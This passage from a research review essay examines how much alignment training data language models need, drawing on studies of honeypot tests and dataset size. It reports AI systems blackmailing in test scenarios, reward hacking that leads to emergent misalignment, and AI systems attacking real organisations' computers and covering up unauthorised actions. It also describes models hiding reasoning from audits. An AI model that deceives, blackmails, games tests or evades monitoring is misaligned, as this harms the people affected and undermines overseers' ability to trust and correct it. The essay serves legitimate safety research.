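The most effective dataset in the study was also the smallest. In each conversation, a user asks for advice about an ethically difficult situation, so the user faces the dilemma and the assistant has nothing to gain. In one example, a security engineer at an electricity grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act on more of the network without human approval. The assistant explains the trade-offs, suggests ways to speed up approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

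| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour on the three honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, better-reasoned responses | 29 million | about 3% |
| Honeypots, better-reasoned responses | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset matched the largest honeypot set with a twenty-eighth of the tokens. It also had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the separate audit, ahead of both sizes of honeypot set. This is strong evidence against judging an alignment dataset by its size, and shows that a small set can affect behaviour in situations quite unlike its examples.

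Much of the benefit came from rewriting the responses. Claude first drafted and revised the user's question, then wrote a response with a system prompt that encouraged it to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Finally, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the revision of the questions, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full version. When they left out the final rewriting of the responses, it was 19%, barely better than with no training.

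That result complicates the comparison with the honeypots. Advice conversations did very little until Claude rewrote the responses, and the researchers describe no such rewriting for the honeypot data. The two datasets therefore differ in how carefully the responses were written as well as in the situations they cover. Training on rewritten honeypot responses might have reached 1% with far fewer than 85 million tokens, and might even have led to better results on the audit. The experiment shows that 3 million good tokens can be enough for these tests, but not how much of the benefit came from the rewriting and how much from the situations.

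### More documents and more varied settings

The researchers also fine-tuned a base model on synthetic documents, then on a small set of ordinary chats so that it could hold a conversation. As little as 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced misalignment on the honeypots, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

Here, more data kept helping over a long range. A large mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, a varied collection of more than 300 million tokens cut it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. The smaller collections weren't random subsets of the larger ones, so differences in content may explain part of the trend, though Kutasov and colleagues doubt the effect was noticeable. These rates can't be compared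 directly with those for the advice data, because the starting models differed and the documents' figures cover only the blackmail test.

Documents that imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, worked best, along with open-ended discussions of the constitution. Models learned facts less well from documents that had been turned into questions and answers. The researchers also added about 12,000 stories in which characters set healthy boundaries or stay calm in difficult conversations, which reduced misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories added 30 million tokens as well as a new kind of story, and the researchers aren't sure whether the focus on mental health was necessary.

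A simple change to reinforcement learning gives clearer evidence that broader coverage helps. The original training tasks were mostly harmful requests in plain chats. The researchers kept the requests but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of them. The model never needed the tools, but it improved noticeably faster on the honeypot tests, perhaps because the settings now looked a little more like those in which an AI agent works. Developers can therefore widen a dataset's coverage without collecting new requests.

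### Dataset size across ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* provides a broader, though less direct, test of whether size matters. For each of ten failures, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would fix it in a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. The score for each benchmark b was the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

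$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, so a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero overall.

The researchers then compared each method's score with its number of training examples. The correlations below are rank correlations, which are 1 when the higher-scoring method always uses more data and 0 when there is no consistent relationship.

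| Alignment failure | Median training examples | Correlation between dataset size and score |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | 430–470 | 0.64 |
| Hallucination | 2,800 | 0.66, but with almost no difference in size |
| Reward hacking | 1,000 | 0.44, from only 34 methods |
| Concealing uncertainty | 2,010 | Near zero |
| Prompt injection | 1,490 | Near zero |
| Jailbreaks | 900 | Near zero |
| Deception | 430–470 | Near zero |
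| Sycophancy | 430–470 | Near zero |
| Privacy violation | 350 | Near zero, slightly negative trend |
| Social bias | 300 | Near zero, slightly negative trend |

Power seeking, which here means taking resources or influence that a task doesn't need, is the one clear exception. The lowest-scoring tenth of its methods used 286 examples on average, and the highest-scoring tenth used 530. For hallucination, the averages were 2,730 and 2,845, a difference too small to mean much. The estimates for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, are too uncertain to support a conclusion.

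Even the power-seeking trend may not be an effect of size. The agents built on one another's results, and their later methods were usually better and more complex, so larger datasets may have coincided with other improvements. The half-hour time limit also kept every dataset fairly small. A method that needs 100,000 examples could not have succeeded under that limit, and the near-zero correlations are not evidence about datasets of that size.

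### Good scores on one benchmark

The same study shows how easily training can improve a model's score on one test without helping much on others. In one experiment, the agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document or other data it is processing. The researchers scored them on a single benchmark, and the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two benchmarks that the agents had not worked on, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

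The researchers repeated this with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents, with a different benchmark for each team. Across the teams, the typical agent's best method closed 24% to 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. When they tried each team's winning method on benchmarks it had not been tuned for, the average change was close to zero.

Agents that had to improve several benchmarks at once found methods that carried over much better. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. Methods that the researchers picked with the help of that benchmark also beat the untrained model in nearly all the Petri audits, which use longer conversations, and worked on larger models. Using several tests with different wording and scenarios makes it harder for a method to succeed by learning the quirks of one test.

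The benchmark scores only partly predicted behaviour in audits. The researchers audited four methods for fixing deception, ranging from the bottom of the benchmark ranking to the top. On Petri's scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. The weakest method scored 8.1, worse than no training, although its benchmark score was slightly positive. A mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method was no better, at 5.7. The prompt injection audits showed a similar pattern, with most of the gain reached by the middle of the ranking. Small models trained for half an hour may have little room to become safer than that, or the benchmarks may stop measuring anything the audit can detect beyond that point.

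A further experiment on sycophancy suggests that the training method can matter more than either the size or the content of the dataset. The researchers restricted what the agents could do and compared the best results:

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| SFT on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| SFT on any data they could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a loss term for matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
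| Any method | 26.4% |

Letting the agents build better data didn't help while they had to use plain SFT, but adding one loss term roughly quadrupled the result. Each condition was run only once, on a model with 2 billion parameters, and the researchers did not check these versions on the hidden benchmark. The result is still a reason for caution when a small dataset appears to fail, since a different training method might have worked.

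### 2,400 examples for Claude Opus 4.8

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* bases its most striking claim for a small set on a much larger model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, the task of fixing all ten failures in that checkpoint. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, scoring each with Petri.

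The best solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. It brought the checkpoint to 65% on the audit's alignment score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The researchers contrast the 2,400 examples with the roughly 300,000 preference pairs used to train Tülu 3 and the more than 1.4 million used for Llama 2.

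That contrast makes alignment seem to need less data than it does. Before the 2,400 examples, the checkpoint had already received supervised training that included an unknown number of other alignment examples. The preference data for Tülu 3 and Llama 2 was also meant to make those models more helpful in general, whereas the 2,400 examples were meant to fix ten specific failures in Sonnet 5.

Some of the 65% may also come from luck or from features of that audit, because Sonnet 5 was working to improve the audit result and the researchers reported the best of more than 50 attempts. They did reject any version that over-refused or showed more signs of recognising the audit as a test. These checks were necessary, since in two related runs on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, every version that outscored the eventual winner had failed the over-refusal check.

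Given those limits, the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a few thousand examples can correct known, measurable failures in a model that is already partly aligned. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers now use to build much of a model's skill.

### Documents that changed beliefs but not later behaviour

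*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether a much larger dataset could keep a model from learning bad behaviour in later training. Reinforcement learning on flawed coding tasks can teach a model to cheat, for instance by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to cheat sometimes also misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer seems to imply that it is badly behaved in general.

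Inoculation prompting only works if developers control the prompts in that later training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could learn the same idea beforehand. They had Claude models write roughly 56,000 documents (about 200 million tokens) that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. Then they trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect test cases, so the model had to cheat to pass.

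Before the reinforcement learning, the documents seemed to work. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended its view in debates, and approved of examples of its own cheating more than the original model did. But after it learned to cheat, it still became broadly misaligned, with overall misalignment scores from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs. Five runs without the documents or any other protection scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the documents apparently increased misalignment. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

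Part of the gap was there from the start, because the documents had already made the model more willing to use blackmail in one of the tests. The model with the documents still did worse after reinforcement learning when the researchers left that test out.

A second set of documents had the intended effect with less than a third as much text. These 19,000 documents, about 59 million tokens, described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model answered ethical questions by appealing to consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association fairly easily but are much less effective at overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model learns from enormous amounts of pretraining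 text.

If they are right, the amount of data needed depends heavily on what the model already believes, and a figure such as 200 million tokens means little by itself. The experiment used only one model, one set of coding tasks and one size for each collection, and it trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A larger or more specific collection of documents might have succeeded.

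These results are compatible with the benefits that Kutasov and colleagues found. Their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. They say their methods may not stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that later training on reasoning can also weaken the effect of documents.

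The findings are harder to reconcile on whether a model's stated views predict its behaviour. Among Kutasov and colleagues' models, those that answered open-ended questions more in line with the constitution also tended to blackmail less. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the model's answers did not predict what it would do after further training. A model's stated views may therefore be some guide to its present behaviour but little guide to how it will respond to the next stage of training.

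### Why removing bad examples may not be enough

If a small clean set can improve a model's character, deleting every example of bad behaviour from a large set might help too. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that most safety-relevant traits in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and SFT together. Later stages such as reinforcement learning seemed to contribute less, so the SFT data was an obvious place to intervene.

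Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. They studied three traits of a Gemini model whose only post-training was SFT: expressing negative emotions, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario like Anthropic's. By comparing Gemini's training with that of the open model Olmo, they traced the confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model, which wrote the responses in the training data.

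Engels and Nanda found that they could remove the trait by having another teacher write new responses to certain small groups of prompts. Dropping those prompts from the dataset did not remove it. Presumably the remaining responses still carried the original teacher's habits in some form, while the new responses gave the model something else to learn. The choice of teacher had less effect on negative emotion.

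Engels and Nanda still can't identify which examples, or which features of them, cause the habits that survive filtering. Some examples may contain versions of a trait too mild for a filter to detect. Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from a teacher that started from the same weights, even when the training text is unrelated to those traits. Or the model may infer from many small cues what sort of assistant would write such responses, and then behave like that assistant in general.

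Kutasov and colleagues' first honeypot dataset fits this account. They had filtered out every transcript with bad behaviour, but training on the rest hardly helped until Claude wrote new responses with better reasons. In both studies, writing new responses helped more than deleting examples. A developer who only discards suspect examples may end up with a smaller dataset that teaches nearly the same things.

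### Anthropic's assessment in late 2026

By December 2026, Anthropic had been applying the lessons of the honeypot work to its released models for some time, but its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was still cautious. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the judgement of people who work closely with the models, but they give no figures for how often training fails to carry over.

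Lindsey also mentions more serious behaviour than the honeypots tested for. AI systems including Claude have attacked the computer systems of real people and organisations, and have tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow. Lindsey doesn't attribute these incidents to the size of any dataset, but they show that an AI system can do well on a set of fictional dilemmas and still misbehave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility when they reported their results.

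Such misconduct may also become harder to detect. An audit like Petri depends on what a model writes and does, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. A model could then give the right answer in an audit for reasons that don't appear in the transcript, so the team is putting more effort into methods that read a model's internal activations.

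## How much suitable alignment data is needed and how much exists

When a score stops rising, more data from the same pool would improve that model little, as far as one test can detect. The plateau doesn't measure how much good data exists elsewhere or how much people could make. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, adding more forum answers brought no gain, but adding 30 dialogues, which the training set had lacked, greatly improved the model's conversations. If a pool contains a fixed number of lessons, as in the earlier illustration, we can roughly estimate that number from a plateau, but not how many lessons the pool lacks.

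A decline in performance as data is added also doesn't measure how much good data exists. It usually points to bad examples, an unbalanced mixture or too much training, and the best remedy for over-refusal was to add data. To find out whether good data is scarce, a developer has to estimate separately how much is needed and how much exists.

### Scrutiny or delegation

The amount of alignment data needed determines how a developer can guard against mistakes in it. Some mistakes happen because a response is too hard for people to judge. These are especially worrying, since they reward a model for deceiving its evaluators and become more common as models improve. But carelessness could do as much damage, because even a perfect training method would fail if annotators misread their instructions and marked the wrong responses as better.

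A developer who needs millions of examples has to delegate, which means choosing annotators, writing clear instructions, checking samples of their work, and watching for anyone who deliberately adds bad examples. If a few thousand examples are enough, the developer could even give the public a say in each one.

If each of the 1.4 million comparisons collected for Llama 2 took five minutes, the whole set would take about 117,000 hours, or nearly 60 years of full-time work for one person. The 2,400 examples used to correct the early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint would take one person little more than a year, even at an hour each.

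Alignment researchers were already debating in 2022 how much data alignment would need. One argument for needing little is that larger models learn a given task from fewer examples. Another is that a capable model already understands what people want, so training only has to get it to act on that understanding, and an instruction such as "do what your users intend" contains very little information. Data quality may also matter mainly in the last rounds of training, which would let developers use lower-quality data early and carefully check only a small final set.

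However, a reward signal carries little information per attempt. Reinforcement learning systems that start from scratch need tens or hundreds of millions of attempts to master simple video games. As models take on more specialised work, people may also have to specify more about how they should do it. Teaching a model how people will evaluate it might reduce the number of examples it needs, but it could also help the model exploit the evaluation.

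One researcher in that debate hoped that a few hundred hours of human feedback would be enough, because developers would be more willing to pay for a small amount. Another replied that existing systems already used thousands of hours, and thought developers would probably spend more than 1% of their total training costs on alignment, which could pay for over a hundred times as much feedback. Both figures were guesses, and they concern what developers would be willing to pay as much as what models need.

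### Whether larger models need more examples

Canale's pilot tests the first of these arguments directly. Canale took Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and trained a small set of added weights until each model met a fixed safety target without losing more than two points on a knowledge test. The resulting exponents describe how the required computation grows. Processing one example takes computation in proportion to model size N, so the number of examples has an exponent that is lower by one:

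$$\text{examples needed} \propto N^{\alpha - 1}$$

The last column below applies this formula to a model ten times as large.

| Failure | Exponent for computation | Exponent for examples | Examples needed at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −1.05 | about 9% as many |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | −0.52 | about 30% as many |
| Sycophancy, original runs | 0.89 | −0.11 | about 78% as many |
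| Sycophancy, with two extra runs | 0.83 | −0.17 | about 68% as many |

Larger models needed fewer examples for the first two failures. For sycophancy, the margin of error includes the possibility that they needed slightly more. Extra runs can change such estimates substantially. The one planned run at 72 billion parameters met the sycophancy target only at the end of training, which looked like a sudden jump in difficulty, but the two later runs met it after 128 to 256 examples.

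The result for false answers partly reflects where the models started. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest was already close to the target of 10%. Canale also tried a target of halving each model's initial rate of false answers. The exponent for computation rose from 0.09, measured in the same way, to 0.57. Larger models still seemed to need fewer examples, but the advantage was much smaller.

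Sycophancy, measured as the share of answers that matched the user's stated view, rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the number of examples needed to correct it did not clearly rise. How often a model misbehaves therefore does not reliably predict how much data is needed to correct the behavior.

The number of examples needed may also stop falling as models get larger, which would correspond to an exponent of 1 for computation. When Canale fitted only the models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for dispositions. Curves that allow the exponent to change with size gave 1.15 and 0.99 for the largest model. The uncertainty is large, especially for false answers, where the range is 0.04 to 2.34. A repeat on the Qwen3 family confirmed that both exponents were below 1 overall, but the result for dispositions depended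 on the smallest model.

There is a mathematical reason to be wary of extrapolating from small models. Suppose that correcting one risk in a small model requires 90 units, growing with model size to the power of 0.5, while correcting another requires 10 units, growing to the power of 1.2. The total starts at 100 units and at first grows with an exponent of 0.57. Extending that trend to a model 100 times larger gives about 1,400 units. The true requirement would be about 3,400, because the second risk would have grown from a tenth of the total to nearly three quarters. Canale proves that a sum of power laws with different exponents always bends upwards in this way.

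That argument assumes that each correction needs its own data, which wasn't entirely true in the pilot. Training against false answers also lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy barely affected either. A developer may therefore need less data for some corrections, but can't count on it.

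All of these figures come from questions with two possible answers, in the same format for training and testing, so the models may have partly learned the format. The figures also leave out the work of discovering the failure. The experiment with planted backdoors suggests that discovering the failure could be the larger problem, since even 4,096 examples of general safety training usually failed when the trainers didn't know the trigger.

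### Public preference and safety data

By raw count, preference data is plentiful. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describe several public collections. The sizes below for UltraFeedback and OpenAssistant are for the versions Khera and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them |
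|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 385,800 pairs | Reddit users | Reddit users |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | about 169,600 pairs | Language models | People |
| UltraFeedback | 122,270 examples | Several language models | GPT-4 |
| OpenAssistant | 28,334 examples | People | People |

SHP and HH-RLHF alone contain more than half a million comparisons, compared with about 300,000 used for Tülu 3. Other collections include Nectar, in which GPT-4 ranks responses from many models, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels responses for safety as well as helpfulness. The Aya red-teaming set has harmful prompts in eight languages, including some prompts that are harmful only in a particular culture.

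These sizes can't simply be added together, because some collections reuse data from others. Nectar is a mixture from other sources, and both it and UltraFeedback depend on GPT-4's judgement. Bianchi and colleagues built their safety examples from questions in an Anthropic dataset, and Pham and colleagues reused those examples. Olmo 3's developers drew safety examples for both supervised and preference training from the same three datasets, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. These supplied 150,000 of the 2.15 million supervised training conversations (7%) and 26,000 of the 270,000 preference pairs (10%).

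The sources of the data also limit what a model can learn from it. SHP's comments come from 18 Reddit forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Its labels record which of two comments Reddit users preferred, and users may prefer a comment because it is funny or because they agree with it, as well as because it gives good advice. Such a dataset seems unlikely to teach an AI agent what to do when it discovers that it can disable its own monitoring.

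*Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted how often certain themes came up in the reasons annotators gave for their choices in HelpSteer2, a preference dataset. It compared the results with answers to PRISM, a survey about what people want from AI.

| Theme | HelpSteer2 reasons | PRISM survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
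| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

The comparison is rough because it counts keywords, and a survey about values will naturally bring up fairness more often than a comparison of two recipes does. But at a rate of 0.7%, anyone hoping to learn about fairness by collecting more of the same data would need about 143,000 annotations to get 1,000 that mention it.

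Preference datasets also differ in the subjects they cover. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorted examples in which a user makes a claim, and found that those from HH-RLHF were mostly about facts. Community Alignment, a newer dataset, had relatively more about morality, relationships and how people see themselves. A smaller dataset could therefore give a developer more examples of moral judgement than a larger one.

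Even a preference pair on the right subject may teach little if its two responses are nearly the same. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared reward-model scores for the preferred and rejected responses in several datasets. The gaps varied more in UltraFeedback and two mixed collections than in HelpSteer, whose near-identical responses may give a weaker signal. It also found that even preferred responses tended to score lower when the prompt was badly written, so a large pool may contain many pairs in which neither response is worth imitating.

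The clearest shortage is in data about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist correction. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Pretraining* that the three safety datasets used for Olmo 3 focus on dangerous knowledge and toxic content, and they call for open datasets on catastrophic misalignment. One of their models, which had already learned to avoid deception and power-seeking, became slightly worse at this after training on Olmo 3's data.

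### Synthetic documents about AI behaviour

Tice and colleagues tried to fill the gap by adding machine-written text during pretraining. They started with 4,174 questions written by Claude Opus 4.5, each giving an AI a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, language models wrote news articles, lectures, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and chooses well or badly. The researchers held back the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

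The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. In two versions, synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training data. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
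| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, which agrees with Engels and Nanda's finding that new responses helped more than deletion. Much of the benefit remained after later training. After both models had the same supervised and preference training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

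A developer may not need the full amount of data or a new base model. When the researchers added only 500 million tokens of good documents in a short extra stage after pretraining, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time after all later training. The rate was 13.2% when they spread about ten times as much synthetic text through the whole of pretraining. The documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

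Models can write alignment data in large quantities. Tice and colleagues produced almost 15 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, partly with small, inexpensive models such as GPT-5 Mini. But the documents cover far fewer different situations. Some 7.5 million of them describe a well-behaved AI in variations on 2,671 scenarios, or about 2,800 documents per scenario. Canale's sycophancy test has a similar problem, since its 2,000 items come from only 55 questions. Counting distinct situations measures coverage better than counting documents, though two distinct situations can still teach the same lesson.

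The good results on the held-back questions suggest that the model learned more than the particular scenarios it was trained on. Still, a single AI model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-choice format and on many of the same themes. The trained models were also too small for realistic tests with tools.

OpenAI ran a harder test with a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained the model on 230,000 of these documents, about 340 million tokens, then taught it to reason about mathematics and code without any further safety training. On the original questions, the good documents helped and the bad ones hurt, as expected, but the differences were smaller. On a varied set of chat tests, models trained on good and bad documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. On tests in which the models acted as agents, their scores did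 not differ significantly on average.

OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, which is possible, but the chat results point to another explanation. If documents about badly behaved AIs helped as much as documents about good ones, the model probably wasn't learning to copy the behaviour they described. OpenAI also suggests that both kinds made alignment a more prominent subject for the model. In that case, more good examples wouldn't necessarily produce better behaviour.

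### When a few examples outweigh millions of tokens

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the effect of data quantity. The researchers trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of synthetic documents. The documents were set in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One set described AIs that follow a charter, which shares out work by fixed rules. Another described AIs that always pick the cheapest crew.

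The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price led to the same choice, so only the documents could show a model which motive was right. After 190 million tokens about the charter, the largest model followed it 90% of the time when the two motives conflicted. After the same amount about low prices instead, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

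Next, they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The model trained on charter documents now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still spoke about the charter much as before, so ordinary conversation would not have revealed the change. Its counterpart chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Across model sizes, the make-up of the fine-tuning data affected behaviour more than even large changes in the number of documents.

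This is a serious problem for any estimate of need that counts only tokens or examples. Thousands of examples did not teach the model which motive should win, because both motives explained them equally well. The 164 examples that separated the motives had far more influence. The influence of so few examples also strengthens the case for scrutiny. In a set as large as Olmo 3's, 2% would be 43,000 conversations, which is too many for experts to debate, and a routine check could easily miss a subtle problem in them.

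Documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. In another experiment, fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Models learned those five fully, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. If this holds more widely, a developer can't make up for a situation missing from the demonstrations just by writing at length about the relevant principle.

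The setting was artificial, and most results come from a single training run. Fine-tuning on ship assignments may override the documents' effect more easily than a broad mixture of real conversations would. Baines and colleagues conclude that documents help most when the later training is sound and complete. This is consistent with the more lasting benefits that Kutasov and colleagues found.

### Paying people to write moral reasoning

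If machine-written text covers too few situations, human writers might widen the range. *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, 2026), a short proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in November, makes this argument. AI companies already pay professionals to show models how to use office software, so they could also pay scholars and moral thinkers from different traditions to work through hard dilemmas in detail. Some of them could play the assistant in long conversations, which would produce more text for the money. The proposal suggests collecting at least two gigabytes of text and keeping some back for testing.

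Two gigabytes of English text is about 330 million words, at roughly six bytes per word. Writing that much carefully, at 500 words an hour, would take about 670,000 hours and cost $67 million at $100 an hour. Recording people as they talk would be much quicker, taking about 37,000 hours at 150 words a minute, though spoken reasoning may be less careful and would need editing.

A developer could easily afford a smaller collection. The advice dataset that worked well for Kutasov and colleagues had 3 million tokens, or just over 2 million words. At the same speed and pay, people could write that much in about 4,500 hours for $450,000. The proposal gives no reason for choosing two gigabytes, and if 3 million good tokens can change a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, a developer could reasonably start with that amount.

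It is less clear that people need to write the data, since Claude wrote the advice dataset. testingthewaters asserts that machine-written documents are less diverse and have recognisable turns of phrase, but offers no measurements. Developers can make machine-written data more varied by starting from human sources. Tice and colleagues got a wider range of scenarios when they gave the model passages from essays and interviews, much as Zhu and colleagues had done with web pages.

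Human writing has a stronger advantage where developers worry about the traits a model passes on, such as those that survived filtering in Engels and Nanda's study. Text from people wouldn't carry a particular model's habits unless the writers used AI. It would contain human errors and biases, but these are less likely to be the same everywhere if the writers come from many traditions.

This kind of variety creates a problem, because thoughtful people from different traditions will sometimes reach opposite conclusions. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture with 10% of examples favouring the charter and 10% favouring low prices, both motives became weaker. Moral reasoning is richer than ship assignments, and a model might learn from such disagreement how to weigh considerations fairly, but it might also learn that almost any conclusion is acceptable. The developer would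 still have to decide which disagreements to keep and which to settle, which takes more judgement than collecting the text.

A fairly cheap experiment could test whether human-written answers are worth paying for. Researchers could give the same few thousand dilemmas to people and to several AI models, edit both sets of answers to the same standard and length, and train identical models on each set. They could then compare how the trained models handle situations that neither set covers, both before and after further training on ordinary tasks.
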